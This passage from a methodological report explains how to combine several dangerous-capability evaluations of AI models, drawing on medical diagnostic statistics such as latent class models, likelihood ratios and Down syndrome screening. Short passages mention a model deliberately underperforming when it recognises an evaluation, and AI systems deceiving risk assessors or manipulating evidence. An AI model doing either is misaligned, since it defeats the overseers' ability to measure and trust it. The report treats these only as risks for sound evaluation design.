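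Contamination can cause shared false alarms, because a model whose training data contained the questions from several tests can score too high on all of them. Requiring two or three positives offers little protection against this, because contamination can produce them all. A model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises an evaluation could also make several tests miss at once.

Developers can reduce these shared errors by making the tests less alike. They could have a second team do the elicitation for some tests, grade others by hand, and write new questions for the rest. Running five sets of multiple-choice questions on the same harness doesn't protect against shared errors much better than running one set.

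### Estimating error rates without a reference test

To calculate *c* directly, we would have to know which models are really dangerous. Medical researchers who lack a perfect test often use latent class models, the method that produced the tuberculosis error rates discussed earlier. This method assumes that each patient belongs to one of two latent (hidden) groups, infected or uninfected.

The method works backwards from how often each combination of results occurs. If *P* is the share of people who are infected, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sensitivities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the false-alarm rates, and the tests are independent, then:

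P(both tests positive) = *P* *S*₁*S*₂ + (1 − *P*) *a*₁*a*₂

The first term represents the infected people both tests catch, and the second represents the uninfected people both wrongly flag. Each combination of results has an equation like this. The researcher looks for values of *P* and the error rates that make the equations fit the observed numbers.

With two tests, the data can't determine the answer. The five unknowns are *P*, two sensitivities and two false-alarm rates. Two tests produce four combinations of results, but their shares must add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent facts. Statisticians call the error rates unidentifiable.

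Dendukuri and Joseph show how serious this is with data on 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, whom doctors had tested for an intestinal parasite called Strongyloides. A stool examination was positive for 40 of them (25%), and a blood test for 125 (77%). Both tests were positive for 38 people and neither was for 35. Very different accounts fit these numbers perfectly:

| | Share infected | Stool examination | Blood test |
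|---|---|---|---|
| The stool examination is perfect | 25% | No errors | Misses 5%, wrongly flags 71% |
| The blood test is perfect | 77% | Misses 70%, wrongly flags 5% | No errors |
| Everyone is infected | 100% | Misses 75% | Misses 23% |

Under the last account, the tests must also share some of their misses, because they agree more often than chance would explain. Testing more patients wouldn't help us choose between the accounts, because each would still fit the data.

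The choice has to come from outside the data. Dendukuri and Joseph asked specialists in tropical medicine how accurate they thought the tests were, and combined these opinions with the test results. When they assumed the tests were independent, their best estimate was that 76% of the refugees had the parasite. When they allowed for conditional dependence of unknown strength, the estimate rose to between 82% and 85%, depending on the model. With the largest possible covariances, it was over 90%. They warn that the specialists' opinions would still influence the answer even with an infinite sample.

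If the tests are independent, three tests yield seven independent facts, just enough for the seven unknowns, and four tests yield 15 facts for nine unknowns. Dependence can add more unknowns than the six spare facts can determine. Four tests form six pairs, and each pair can have one covariance among the infected and another among the uninfected, which adds 12 unknowns. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance which tests are likely to err together.

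The data may not reveal which pairs of tests are dependent. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested this by simulating 504,000 data sets. Each contained the results of four tests on between 500 and 5,000 patients, and only the first two tests tended to miss the same patients. The researchers then fitted a model that wrongly assumed independence and looked for pairs of tests whose results it fitted poorly. A standard method singled out the right pair 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests 65% of the time.

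A latent class model treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. When two tests miss the same patients, the model tends to classify those patients as healthy, so it overestimates both tests' sensitivity and counts other tests' correct detections as false alarms. In the simulations, the sensitivity overestimate was typically about 9 percentage points and sometimes reached 40. In an AI battery, this bias would make the tests with the shared fault look like the best ones.

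Newer methods still depend heavily on knowing the structure of the errors. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested a more flexible kind of latent class model. It did much better than assuming independence when they specified which tests were dependent. When the model had to infer this, it did reasonably well if the dependence existed only among the infected or only among the uninfected, but it often failed to reach a solution in more complicated cases. However, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that even wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

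This method would be harder for AI developers to use than for doctors. Developers have dozens of frontier models to test rather than thousands of patients, and many of those models are closely related. The two hidden groups also might not be the dangerous and the harmless models, because the method finds whichever division best explains the results. That could be the division between newer and older models.

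### What correlations between benchmarks can tell us

Correlations between AI capability benchmarks are well documented and high. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of frontier models (some are the same model with different settings) that had scores on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks ranked the configurations in positively correlated orders, and the average correlation was 0.79. Zhu cites an earlier study of 591 models and twelve tests that found an average of 0.73.

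Safety benchmarks agree much less. Desai and colleagues compared the rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly across the two kinds as within each kind, but pairs of benchmarks meant to measure refusal often had correlations near or below zero, as did pairs meant to measure bias. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between measures of AI agents' safety from several benchmarks.

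A correlation of 0.79 does not measure shared error, nor does one of 0.22 indicate that the tests err independently.

Test scores correlate highly mostly because some models are much more capable than others, and good tests all detect this. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) warns that two tests of persuasion may agree simply because both track general capability. The correlation also depends on which models are tested. Almost any two tests of skill will correlate highly across a sample that runs from tiny models to the largest ones, but the same tests might barely correlate among the five best models, which are the ones a developer has to judge.

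Subtracting general capability from test scores doesn't isolate the errors the tests share. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the "capability" researchers extract from benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, Kearns removed the effect of scale from the scores on one leaderboard, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation can also reflect real differences in specific skills. Two programming tests, for example, would still correlate because some models are especially good at programming. Subtracting general capability also removes some of the truth along with the errors, because general capability is part of what makes a model dangerous.

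Low correlations are no more reassuring, because they may mean that the tests measure different things, that they are very noisy, or that the sample is too small. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, two safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

Some of the most dangerous shared faults don't affect the correlations between tests. Suppose weak elicitation lowers every model's score on every test by 20 points. The rankings and correlations stay the same, but all the tests now miss the same dangerous models. A fault that affects only one model, such as contamination or an unusual tendency to refuse, would hardly change a correlation across fifty models, but it could reverse the verdict on that model.

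A developer can look for shared errors more directly by changing a suspected cause while keeping the model the same. For example, they could rerun the whole battery with a different harness, or have a second team elicit the model's abilities from scratch. If only one negative result turns positive, the fault was probably limited to that test. If four turn positive together, the original tests had a common cause of error, and the developer should count their four negatives as closer to one. This method only tests causes someone thinks to change, so it can show that β is large but can't show that it is zero.

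## Weighted scores and likelihood ratios

So far we have assumed that a developer turns each score into a positive or negative result before combining the results. This discards information, because a model that just reaches a cut-off counts the same as one that far exceeds it.

A likelihood ratio measures how much is lost. It is how many times more probable a result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. Our usual test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. A negative result has a ratio of 20% to 95%, or 0.21. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, as before, we can also calculate the ratio for each exact score:

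| Score, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Result | Likelihood ratio of the result | Likelihood ratio of the exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negative | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 1.6 | Negative | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| 1.7 | Positive | 16 | 3.1 |
| 3 | Positive | 16 | 79 |

The scores of 1.6 and 1.7 provide nearly the same evidence, but the cut-off at 1.645 puts them on opposite sides. The developer records the score of 1.6 as a negative, even though it is evidence of danger because it is 2.4 times as common among dangerous models.

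These losses add up over a battery of evaluations. If the developer averaged the five scores and chose a cut-off with the same 2.3% false-alarm rate as the 2-of-5 rule, it would miss 0.02% of dangerous models instead of 0.67%.

### The best rule for a given false-alarm rate

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that flagging the combinations of results with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most true cases for a given false-alarm rate.

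The ultrasound data on Down syndrome from the previous section make a small example. Newman and Kohn give the likelihood ratio for each combination of the two signs:

| Signs on the scan | Fetuses with Down syndrome | Fetuses without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick neck fluid and missing nasal bone | 47.4% | 0.7% | 68.8 |
| Missing nasal bone only | 21.3% | 1.8% | 12 |
| Thick neck fluid only | 16.2% | 8.5% | 1.9 |
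| Neither | 15.0% | 89.1% | 0.2 |

Suppose doctors will accept a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. They flag combinations from the top of the table down until they reach that rate, which happens after the second row. This catches 229 of the 333 affected fetuses. A doctor who only counted signs could not apply this rule, because the second and third rows each have one sign, even though the sign in the second row is six times as strong.

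The general proof compares a likelihood-ratio rule with other rules that have the same false-alarm rate. Suppose a rule flags every combination with a likelihood ratio above 10. A different rule with the same false-alarm rate must drop some of these combinations and flag others with ratios of 10 or less. Dropping enough combinations to lower the false-alarm rate by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by at least 10 points. Adding enough of the others to bring the false-alarm rate back up raises the detection rate by at most 10 points. The new rule therefore can't catch more than the old one.

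The rule needs the *joint* likelihood ratio, the ratio for the whole combination of results. Multiplying the ratios of the individual tests gives the joint ratio only if the tests are conditionally independent. For the two ultrasound signs, Newman and Kohn multiply 7.0 by 27.8 and get 194, but the true figure is 68.8. If 6% of fetuses have Down syndrome, a fetus with both signs has an 81% chance of having it, not the 92.5% implied by the multiplied ratio.

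McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, applied the result to medicine. They showed that the best way to combine several markers is the risk score, the probability of disease given all the markers. The risk score rises with the joint likelihood ratio, so both rank patients in the same order. At any given false-alarm rate, no other combination of the markers detects more disease. Doctors can use the score without agreeing on how bad each kind of error is, but they need to agree on that to choose a cut-off.

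If a developer is willing to compare the two errors, it can calculate the cut-off. Suppose a share *P* of models is dangerous and a false pass is *L* times as harmful as a false alarm. The expected harm is lowest if the developer declares the threshold crossed whenever:

Joint likelihood ratio > (1 − *P*) / (*P* × *L*)

If one model in ten is dangerous and a false pass is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off for the likelihood ratio is 0.09. The developer should then declare the threshold crossed even when the test results are ten times as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

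### When the rule is a weighted sum

If the tests are independent, we multiply their likelihood ratios, which is the same as adding the logarithms. For a test whose scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the logarithm is:

log(likelihood ratio) = *dx* − *d*²/2

Here *x* is a model's score on a test and *d* is the average dangerous model's score, both measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless models. The second term is the same for every model, so it only moves the cut-off. The best rule therefore multiplies each score by its test's *d* and adds the results. A test that separates the groups by two standard deviations gets twice the weight of one that separates them by one.

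The weighted sum is no longer exact if the spread of scores differs between dangerous and harmless models, because the formula for the likelihood ratio then also contains the square of the score.

Counting positives is the special case in which the developer has only yes/no results from equally accurate independent tests. Each positive then multiplies the likelihood ratio by the same amount, so only the number of positives matters. With our five usual tests, one positive and four negatives have a joint ratio of 0.03, and two positives and three negatives have one of 2.4. If half of all models are dangerous and a false pass is as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1, so 2-of-5 is the best counting rule. The any-of rule becomes best once a false pass is more than 32 times as harmful as a false alarm. Above about 2,400 times, even five negatives are not enough to clear a model.

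### Four tests and two kinds of capability

The weights depend on how the capability affects the scores, which a developer may not know. Suppose a developer has four independent tests with normally distributed scores, and sets the cut-offs so that every rule has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. A broad capability raises all four scores by 1.5 standard deviations, while a narrow one raises only one score, by 3 standard deviations.

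| Rule | Detects a broad capability | Detects a narrow capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four scores | 91% | 44% |
| All-of | 73% | 11% |
| 3-of-4 | 81% | 15% |
| 2-of-4 | 80% | 25% |
| Any-of | 65% | 79% |

The average does best with the broad capability because the four increases add up while the random errors partly cancel. The sum of the scores rises by 6, and its standard deviation is 2, so the dangerous models are 3 standard deviations above the harmless ones. With the narrow capability, the sum rises by only 3, and the other three tests add only noise.

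Under the any-of rule, keeping the overall false-alarm rate to 5% limits each test to 1.3%, which requires a cut-off of 2.23. A score that rises by 3 will usually exceed this, but one that rises by 1.5 usually won't. The all-of rule is instead poor at detecting narrow capabilities. Its cut-offs are so low that 47% of harmless models exceed each one, but a model with a narrow capability must still exceed them on three tests where it does no better than a harmless model.

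A developer that knew which score the narrow capability would raise could put all the weight on that test and detect 91%. If it knows only that one of the four will rise, the joint likelihood ratio is the average of the ratios for the four possibilities. Consider two models with these scores:

| Scores | Likelihood ratio if the capability is broad | Likelihood ratio if it is narrow |
|---|---|---|
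| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 22.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.5 | 0.22 |

The first model is more worrying if the capability is narrow, and the second is more worrying if it is broad. When the capability is narrow, the highest score largely determines the result, so the best rule works much like an any-of rule.

All these figures assume independent errors. If every pair of tests instead had a correlation of 0.5 among models on the same side of the threshold, the average would detect only 60% of models with the broad capability. A developer that kept the cut-off for independent tests would have a false-alarm rate of 15% instead of 5%. Averaging more tests with the same correlation could not raise the detection rate above 68%.

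Correlation also changes the best weights and can make some of them negative. If the developer knows which score a narrow capability will raise, the best weights are 4 for that test and −1 for each of the others. High scores on the others suggest that something has inflated all four, so the negative weights subtract that inflation. This rule would detect 98%, but it would count high scores on three dangerous-capability tests as evidence of safety. Few developers would want to defend that in public, and the rule would be wrong if the correlation came from real skill.

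### Screening for Down syndrome

Prenatal screening is a good test of these ideas because doctors used the same markers both ways. *First and second trimester antenatal screening for Down's syndrome* (Wald, Rodeck and colleagues, 2003) reports the SURUSS study, which compared the methods in 47,053 pregnancies, 101 of them with Down syndrome, at 25 maternity units.

The combined test, done in the first trimester, uses the neck-fluid measurement and two substances in the mother's blood. The quadruple test, done in the second trimester, uses four substances in her blood. The integrated test puts measurements from both trimesters into one calculation, which multiplies the risk at the mother's age by the likelihood ratio of the measurements. The combined and quadruple tests also include age. A woman tests positive if her final risk exceeds a cut-off, such as 1 in 250.

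Wald and colleagues estimated how many false alarms each test would produce if doctors set the cut-off to detect 85% of cases:

| Test | False alarms at 85% detection |
|---|---|
| Neck fluid alone | 20.0% |
| Combined | 6.1% |
| Quadruple | 6.2% |
| Integrated | 1.2% |

The difference matters because women with a positive result usually have an invasive diagnostic test, which can cause a miscarriage. Wald and colleagues expected the integrated test to lead to the loss of nine unaffected fetuses per 100,000 women screened, compared with 44 for the combined test and 45 for the quadruple test.

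The integrated test uses more measurements than either of the others, so we should also compare it with using both of them separately. The study contains enough detail to do this:

| Method | Cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Combined and quadruple must both be positive (all-of) | 74% | 1.0% |
| Integrated, cut-off 1 in 50 | 81% | 0.7% |
| Either combined or quadruple is enough (any-of) | 93% | 9.8% |
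| Integrated, same detection as any-of | 93% | 4.5% |

The separate tests use every marker in the integrated test, plus a second measurement of one of them, but still do worse than the integrated test under either rule. A woman whose results both fall just short of the cut-off is negative under the any-of rule, although the combined results may put her well above it.

These rates call for caution. With only 101 affected pregnancies, Wald and colleagues estimated them from a statistical model instead of counting errors directly. When they checked the model against a hospital's screening programme, it predicted 83% detection for the quadruple test. The programme had achieved 78%, a difference within the range of chance. Wald was also a director of a company that had applied for a patent on the integrated test.

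The American FASTER trial, which Malone and colleagues published in 2005, supports the main finding. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first-trimester test detected 87% of cases, the second-trimester test 81%, and the integrated test 96%. A stepwise version, which gave women at very high risk their results after the first stage, detected 95%, almost as many as the integrated test, because the second calculation included the first measurements.

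Doctors do much worse if they start afresh at the second stage. Hobbins, in *Non invasive prenatal diagnosis screening*, describes a study by Platt and colleagues in which acting on both trimesters' tests in sequence detected 98% of cases but had a false-alarm rate of 17%. For an AI developer that tests in stages, this is a reason to carry the scores from the first stage into the final calculation. (Better measurement eventually overtook all these methods. A newer blood test, which analyses fetal DNA, detects more than 99% of cases with fewer false alarms.)

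### Combining p-values

A developer may know how harmless models score but have few dangerous ones to compare them with. The developer can then calculate a p-value for each test, which is the probability that a harmless model would score at least as high as the model being tested. Statisticians have two classic ways to combine p-values from independent tests.

Ronald Fisher's method multiplies the p-values. If all *n* tests come from a harmless model, −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, which gives an overall p-value. Samuel Stouffer's method converts each p-value into the equivalent number of standard deviations on a bell curve, adds these up and divides by √*n*. If the original scores follow a bell curve, this is equivalent to averaging them.

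The table compares them with an any-of rule that uses only the smallest p-value, with a Šidák correction:

| Method | Four p-values of 0.10 | One of 0.001 and three of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Fisher | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Smallest p-value | 34% | 0.4% |

At a 5% limit, Stouffer's method flags only the first model and the any-of rule flags only the second. Fisher's method flags both, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer that doesn't know whether to expect a broad or a narrow capability. But none of these methods controls the false-pass rate, because they use no information about how dangerous models score.

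### Equal weights

When data are scarce, it is often better not to estimate the weights. Robyn Dawes made this case in his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights have not been optimised, such as one with equal weights. In one of Dawes's examples, which predicted how professors would later rate graduate students, an equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. A sum with regression weights had a correlation of only 0.38 for students not used in the regression, because the regression had partly fitted chance patterns in its sample.

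Equal weights are fairly safe because they detect almost as many dangerous models as the best weights do, while badly chosen weights can detect far fewer. Suppose a capability raises four independent scores by 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 standard deviations, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The best weights detect 86% of dangerous models, and equal weights detect 80%. If the developer reverses the best weights, so that the weakest test counts most, detection falls to 57%.

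Equal weights work only if every score tends to rise with the property being measured and the developer first puts the scores on a common scale. If the developer averages the raw percentages, a test on which models range from 10% to 90% will count for much more than one on which they range from 45% to 55%.

### When a low score cancels an alarming one

A weighted sum lets low scores offset a high one. Suppose a model scores 3 standard deviations above the average for harmless models on one of four tests and 1 below it on the other three. Its mean score equals that of the average harmless model, so the developer clears it. Many people would find this unacceptable in a safety test.

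Letting low scores cancel a high one can be right when all the tests measure one capability, because the low scores are then evidence that the high one was a fluke. In SURUSS, with a cut-off of 1 in 250, the integrated test cleared 3.4% of unaffected pregnancies that the combined test had flagged. It also cleared 1.4% of affected pregnancies that the combined test had flagged, but it caught another 8.8% that the combined test had missed.

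Letting low scores cancel high ones is wrong when meeting any one of several conditions is enough to cross the threshold, because the low scores may belong to a different condition from the high ones. It is also wrong if refusals or weak elicitation have made the low scores misleading.

We can include this possibility in the likelihood ratio. Suppose that one time in five, a test fails on a dangerous model and gives a score typical of a harmless one. The likelihood ratio of any score is then:

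0.2 + 0.8 × (the ratio if the test had worked)

This can never fall below 0.2. However low the score, it can reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by at most a factor of five. A floor of this kind limits how far one low score can pull down the total, and it follows directly from admitting that tests sometimes fail. (The same reasoning puts a ceiling on high scores if contamination sometimes inflates them.)

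A simpler protection is a veto, under which one high enough score counts as crossing the threshold, whatever the average. In the four-test example, the developer could allow a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for the average and 2.5% for the vetoes, which would set the veto at any score above about 2.5. This rule detects at least 85% of models with the broad capability and about 70% or more of those with the narrow one. It is slightly worse than the best simple rule in each case, but the average alone detects only 44% of models with the narrow capability, and the any-of rule detects only 65% of those with the broad one.

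Some researchers prefer not to add scores at all. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and gave each a profile with three entries:

- **Knowledge:** how well the model answers multiple-choice questions, many of them on basic science, adjusted for difficulty.
- **Defence:** how well it holds out when an automated attacker presses it over five rounds of conversation.
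- **Harm:** how often it fails to comply with dangerous requests, and how usable its answers are when it does comply.

Jin and colleagues insist that readers compare the entries one by one and never sum them, partly because the entries have different units and a sum would be meaningless. This is true of the raw numbers, but it isn't a decisive objection to combining the entries, since likelihood ratios and standardised scores have no units. Their own defence score also sums four ratings of different things, including how much dangerous content the model leaked and how well it handled context.

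Their stronger reason is that the entries describe successive stages of misuse, and a good result at one stage doesn't imply a good result at the next. Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in defence, and those with strong defences did not give less usable answers when they complied. A sum could give the same score to a model that knows a lot but always refuses and to one that knows little but answers everything, even though the two pose different problems.

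Even so, Jin and colleagues report one composite, "expected harm", which multiplies the share of requests the model complies with by the average severity of its answers. A product suits stages better than a sum because it is zero if either factor is zero. They warn that expected harm is measured in rubric points and is not a probability of real harm. The AI judge that graded the answers also scored harm 18.4 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use the scores only to rank models. A developer deciding whether a model is past a threshold needs more than a ranking. If the developer publishes only the profile, readers have to choose a combining rule themselves.

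### Composite capability indices

The best-known composite score for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, measures general capability rather than danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calculates it by combining 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to make it easier to compare old and new models, which is hard because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months.

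The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The model is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores. Most models have scores on several benchmarks, and these overlaps link benchmarks that have no models in common. The scale is arbitrary, and according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

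A developer can use this method to set weights even when some results are missing, and without anyone having to say which models are dangerous. But the weights depend on how well each benchmark fits the general pattern, so a benchmark can get a large weight because it tracks overall capability, even if it has little to do with the harm in question.

One number also can't represent different kinds of skill. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both, so the paper uses four. A model could similarly be ordinary overall and exceptional at virology.

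It is also unclear where a capability threshold would lie on such a scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch's index is not tied to anything measurable outside the benchmarks, such as the length of tasks a model can complete. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

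An index is more useful for showing whether progress has sped up, which is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic introduced its own version in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's later finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a difference within the margin of error. That trend is a line through only eight data points.

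### Where the weights can come from

McIntosh and Pepe recommend estimating the weights by regression, which finds the weighted sum that best separates sick from healthy patients. Meisner, Carone and colleagues, in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, choose the weights that detect the largest share of sick patients at a fixed false-alarm rate. Both methods need data from patients already known to be sick or healthy. McIntosh and Pepe claim good weights only "in large samples", and a common rule of thumb asks for at least ten cases per weight. By that rule, weighting five tests of whether a model is dangerous would require at least fifty models known to be dangerous.

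AI developers have far fewer. With five tests and six models, some weighted sum will almost always separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. The few labels that exist are also suspect, because a developer deciding that a model has crossed a threshold usually relies on the same tests whose weights it would now be estimating.

Tests can be compared even when only positive results are checked. Broemeling considers an extreme case of verification bias, in which doctors take a biopsy only if a CT or an MRI scan is positive. In the hypothetical data, CT finds 26 cancers and raises 13 false alarms, while MRI finds 23 and raises 17. We can calculate that a positive CT is about 1.5 times as strong a piece of evidence as a positive MRI, although we can't tell how strong either is. A developer that thoroughly investigates every model flagged by any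 of its tests could compare the tests in the same way.

The developer could also give the tests to people. If biologists who could carry out the dangerous work score 70% and novices 30%, the developer has some idea of which scores indicate danger and which tests best separate the two groups. But the work on the four-axis index found that people and models have different patterns of skill, so a test that separates experts from novices very well may still be one that models can pass by recalling textbooks.

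The developer should set the weights before testing, whatever their source, because they can change the verdict. For example, a model might score 3, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on four independent tests. With equal weights and a 5% false-alarm rate, the model is below the threshold. If the first test counts double, the model is above it.

The developer can also try a range of plausible weights and see whether the verdict changes. It won't change for a model that scores high on everything or low on everything, so the developer doesn't need to settle on exact weights. The verdict does change for the model above, so the developer can't rule out the capability.

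## Expert judgment as the combining rule

A developer that can't settle on weights can give all the results to a group of experts and have them decide whether the model is past the threshold. The experts read the scores, the testers' notes and some of the transcripts, consider what might have gone wrong in each test, and use their own judgment rather than a formula to decide how much each result should count.

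Anthropic relies on expert judgment. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in-house experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision.

Experts can also contribute without combining results. If a virologist grades a model's answers out of ten, the grade is a test result, and the developer can put it into a weighted sum or compare it with a cut-off. Her judgment is the combining rule only when she reviews all the evidence and gives the verdict herself. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies of prediction and concluded that experts are more useful as observers than as combiners, and that they should record what they see in a form a formula can use.

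### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgments about a person with predictions that a clerk could make using a formula or table. He found about twenty studies that tried both, on questions such as who would succeed in training, break parole or recover from a mental illness. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

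William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63, the clinicians in eight, and the other 65 were roughly ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The clinicians' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. In most of the eight studies where the clinicians were better, they had information that the formula lacked.

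In a 1965 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to use scores from a personality test to tell psychosis from neurosis in 861 patients. The average clinician was right 62% of the time and the best one 67%. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

Goldberg later fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's verdicts to imitate that clinician. For most of the 29 clinicians, the weighted sum was more accurate than the clinician. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights to every patient, while a person weighs the same evidence differently from day to day.

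How far this carries over to AI is debatable. Researchers built most of these formulas from hundreds of past cases with known outcomes, and AI developers have no such record. Dawes showed that equal weights avoid part of this problem because nobody has to estimate them. The lack of known outcomes also makes expert judgment less reliable. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed for years about the value of intuition, agreed in 2009 that it is trustworthy only where events follow regular patterns and experts learn quickly whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but a safety team that wrongly clears a model may never discover the mistake, or may discover it through a catastrophe.

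### Overruling the formula

Meehl gave the classic argument for letting experts overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data.

People see too many exceptions to a formula. In 1984 Dano Leli and Susan Filskov tested clinicians on detecting progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. A formula was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% when they worked alone and in 75% when they also saw the formula's answer, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

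Hiring managers make the same mistake. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that tested job applicants but let managers override the results. Employees left sooner when they were hired by managers who overrode the test more often.

Overrides do sometimes help. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where planners could adjust a computer's figure. At three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped most, presumably because planners made them when they knew something specific, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Planners who lowered a forecast were much more likely to improve it than planners who raised one, because the increases were often wishful. For an AI developer with a release date, wishful thinking favors overrides that clear the model.

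### The expert as one more test

We can treat an expert like any other test, with a false-alarm rate and a false-pass rate. If the expert may override the battery only towards caution, a positive from either is enough to declare the threshold crossed, which is the any-of rule. If the expert may override it only towards clearance, both must be positive, which is the all-of rule.

Suppose a developer uses the 2-of-5 rule with our usual tests. Suppose also that an expert, working independently of those tests, wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and misses 30% of dangerous ones.

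| Who decides | False-alarm rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Battery alone | 2.3% | 0.67% |
| Expert may override towards caution only | 12.0% | 0.2% |
| Expert may override towards clearance only | 0.2% | 30.5% |
| Expert may override both ways | 10% | 30% |

An expert who can override both ways has simply replaced the battery.

Real experts see the battery's results and usually give them some weight, so the third row is too pessimistic. Suppose instead that the expert is very good at spotting false alarms. Among the models that the battery flags, she clears half of the harmless ones and only 5% of the dangerous ones. The false-alarm rate falls from 2.3% to 1.1%, but the false-pass rate rises from 0.67% to 5.6%, about eight times as high. If half of all models are dangerous, her review helps only if a false alarm is more than four times as harmful as a false pass, and most people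 would consider a false pass more harmful.

The expert also needs to know how sure she has to be. If a false pass is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off from the previous section is a probability of about 1% that the model is dangerous. An expert who says a model is "probably fine" and means that it has a 5% chance of being dangerous should declare the threshold crossed.

Experts can also share the tests' errors. If weak elicitation has lowered every score, a panel that judges from the scores will be misled. The remedy is to give the panel evidence from outside the tests, for example by letting its members use the model themselves. Anthropic's policy also addresses a more worrying case. Once models can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and they may be able to deceive the people who read it. The policy therefore calls for very high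 standards of evidence at that point, including a careful check on whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

### The case for judgment

People who defend expert judgment argue that tests have faults, which differ from model to model, and that no rule written in advance can account for them. They conclude that someone who has seen the results must decide.

Few people dispute that tests have faults. In one test, Astra refused questions it could have answered, and in another it recalled a software flaw instead of finding one.

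The faults also change from one model to the next: one may refuse, while another may have had the questions in its training data. Tests also become saturated over time, meaning that models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. By early 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated. In a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

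The claim about foresight is weaker. Developers know many of the ways tests fail, and a rule can cover those. It could count refusals as correct answers, and a saturated test as positive until the developer has a harder one. No rule can cover faults that nobody has thought of, but experts may miss those too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on some of its traffic for eleven months. Its risk assessments in that period relied on people who didn't know this.

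Even if all three premises hold, they show only that somebody must judge whether each result is valid, not that the same person should decide what verdict the valid results support. A developer could ask experts which results to discard or correct, have them write down their reasons, and then apply a counting rule to the remaining results. This procedure would work best if the experts didn't know whether their corrections would change the verdict.

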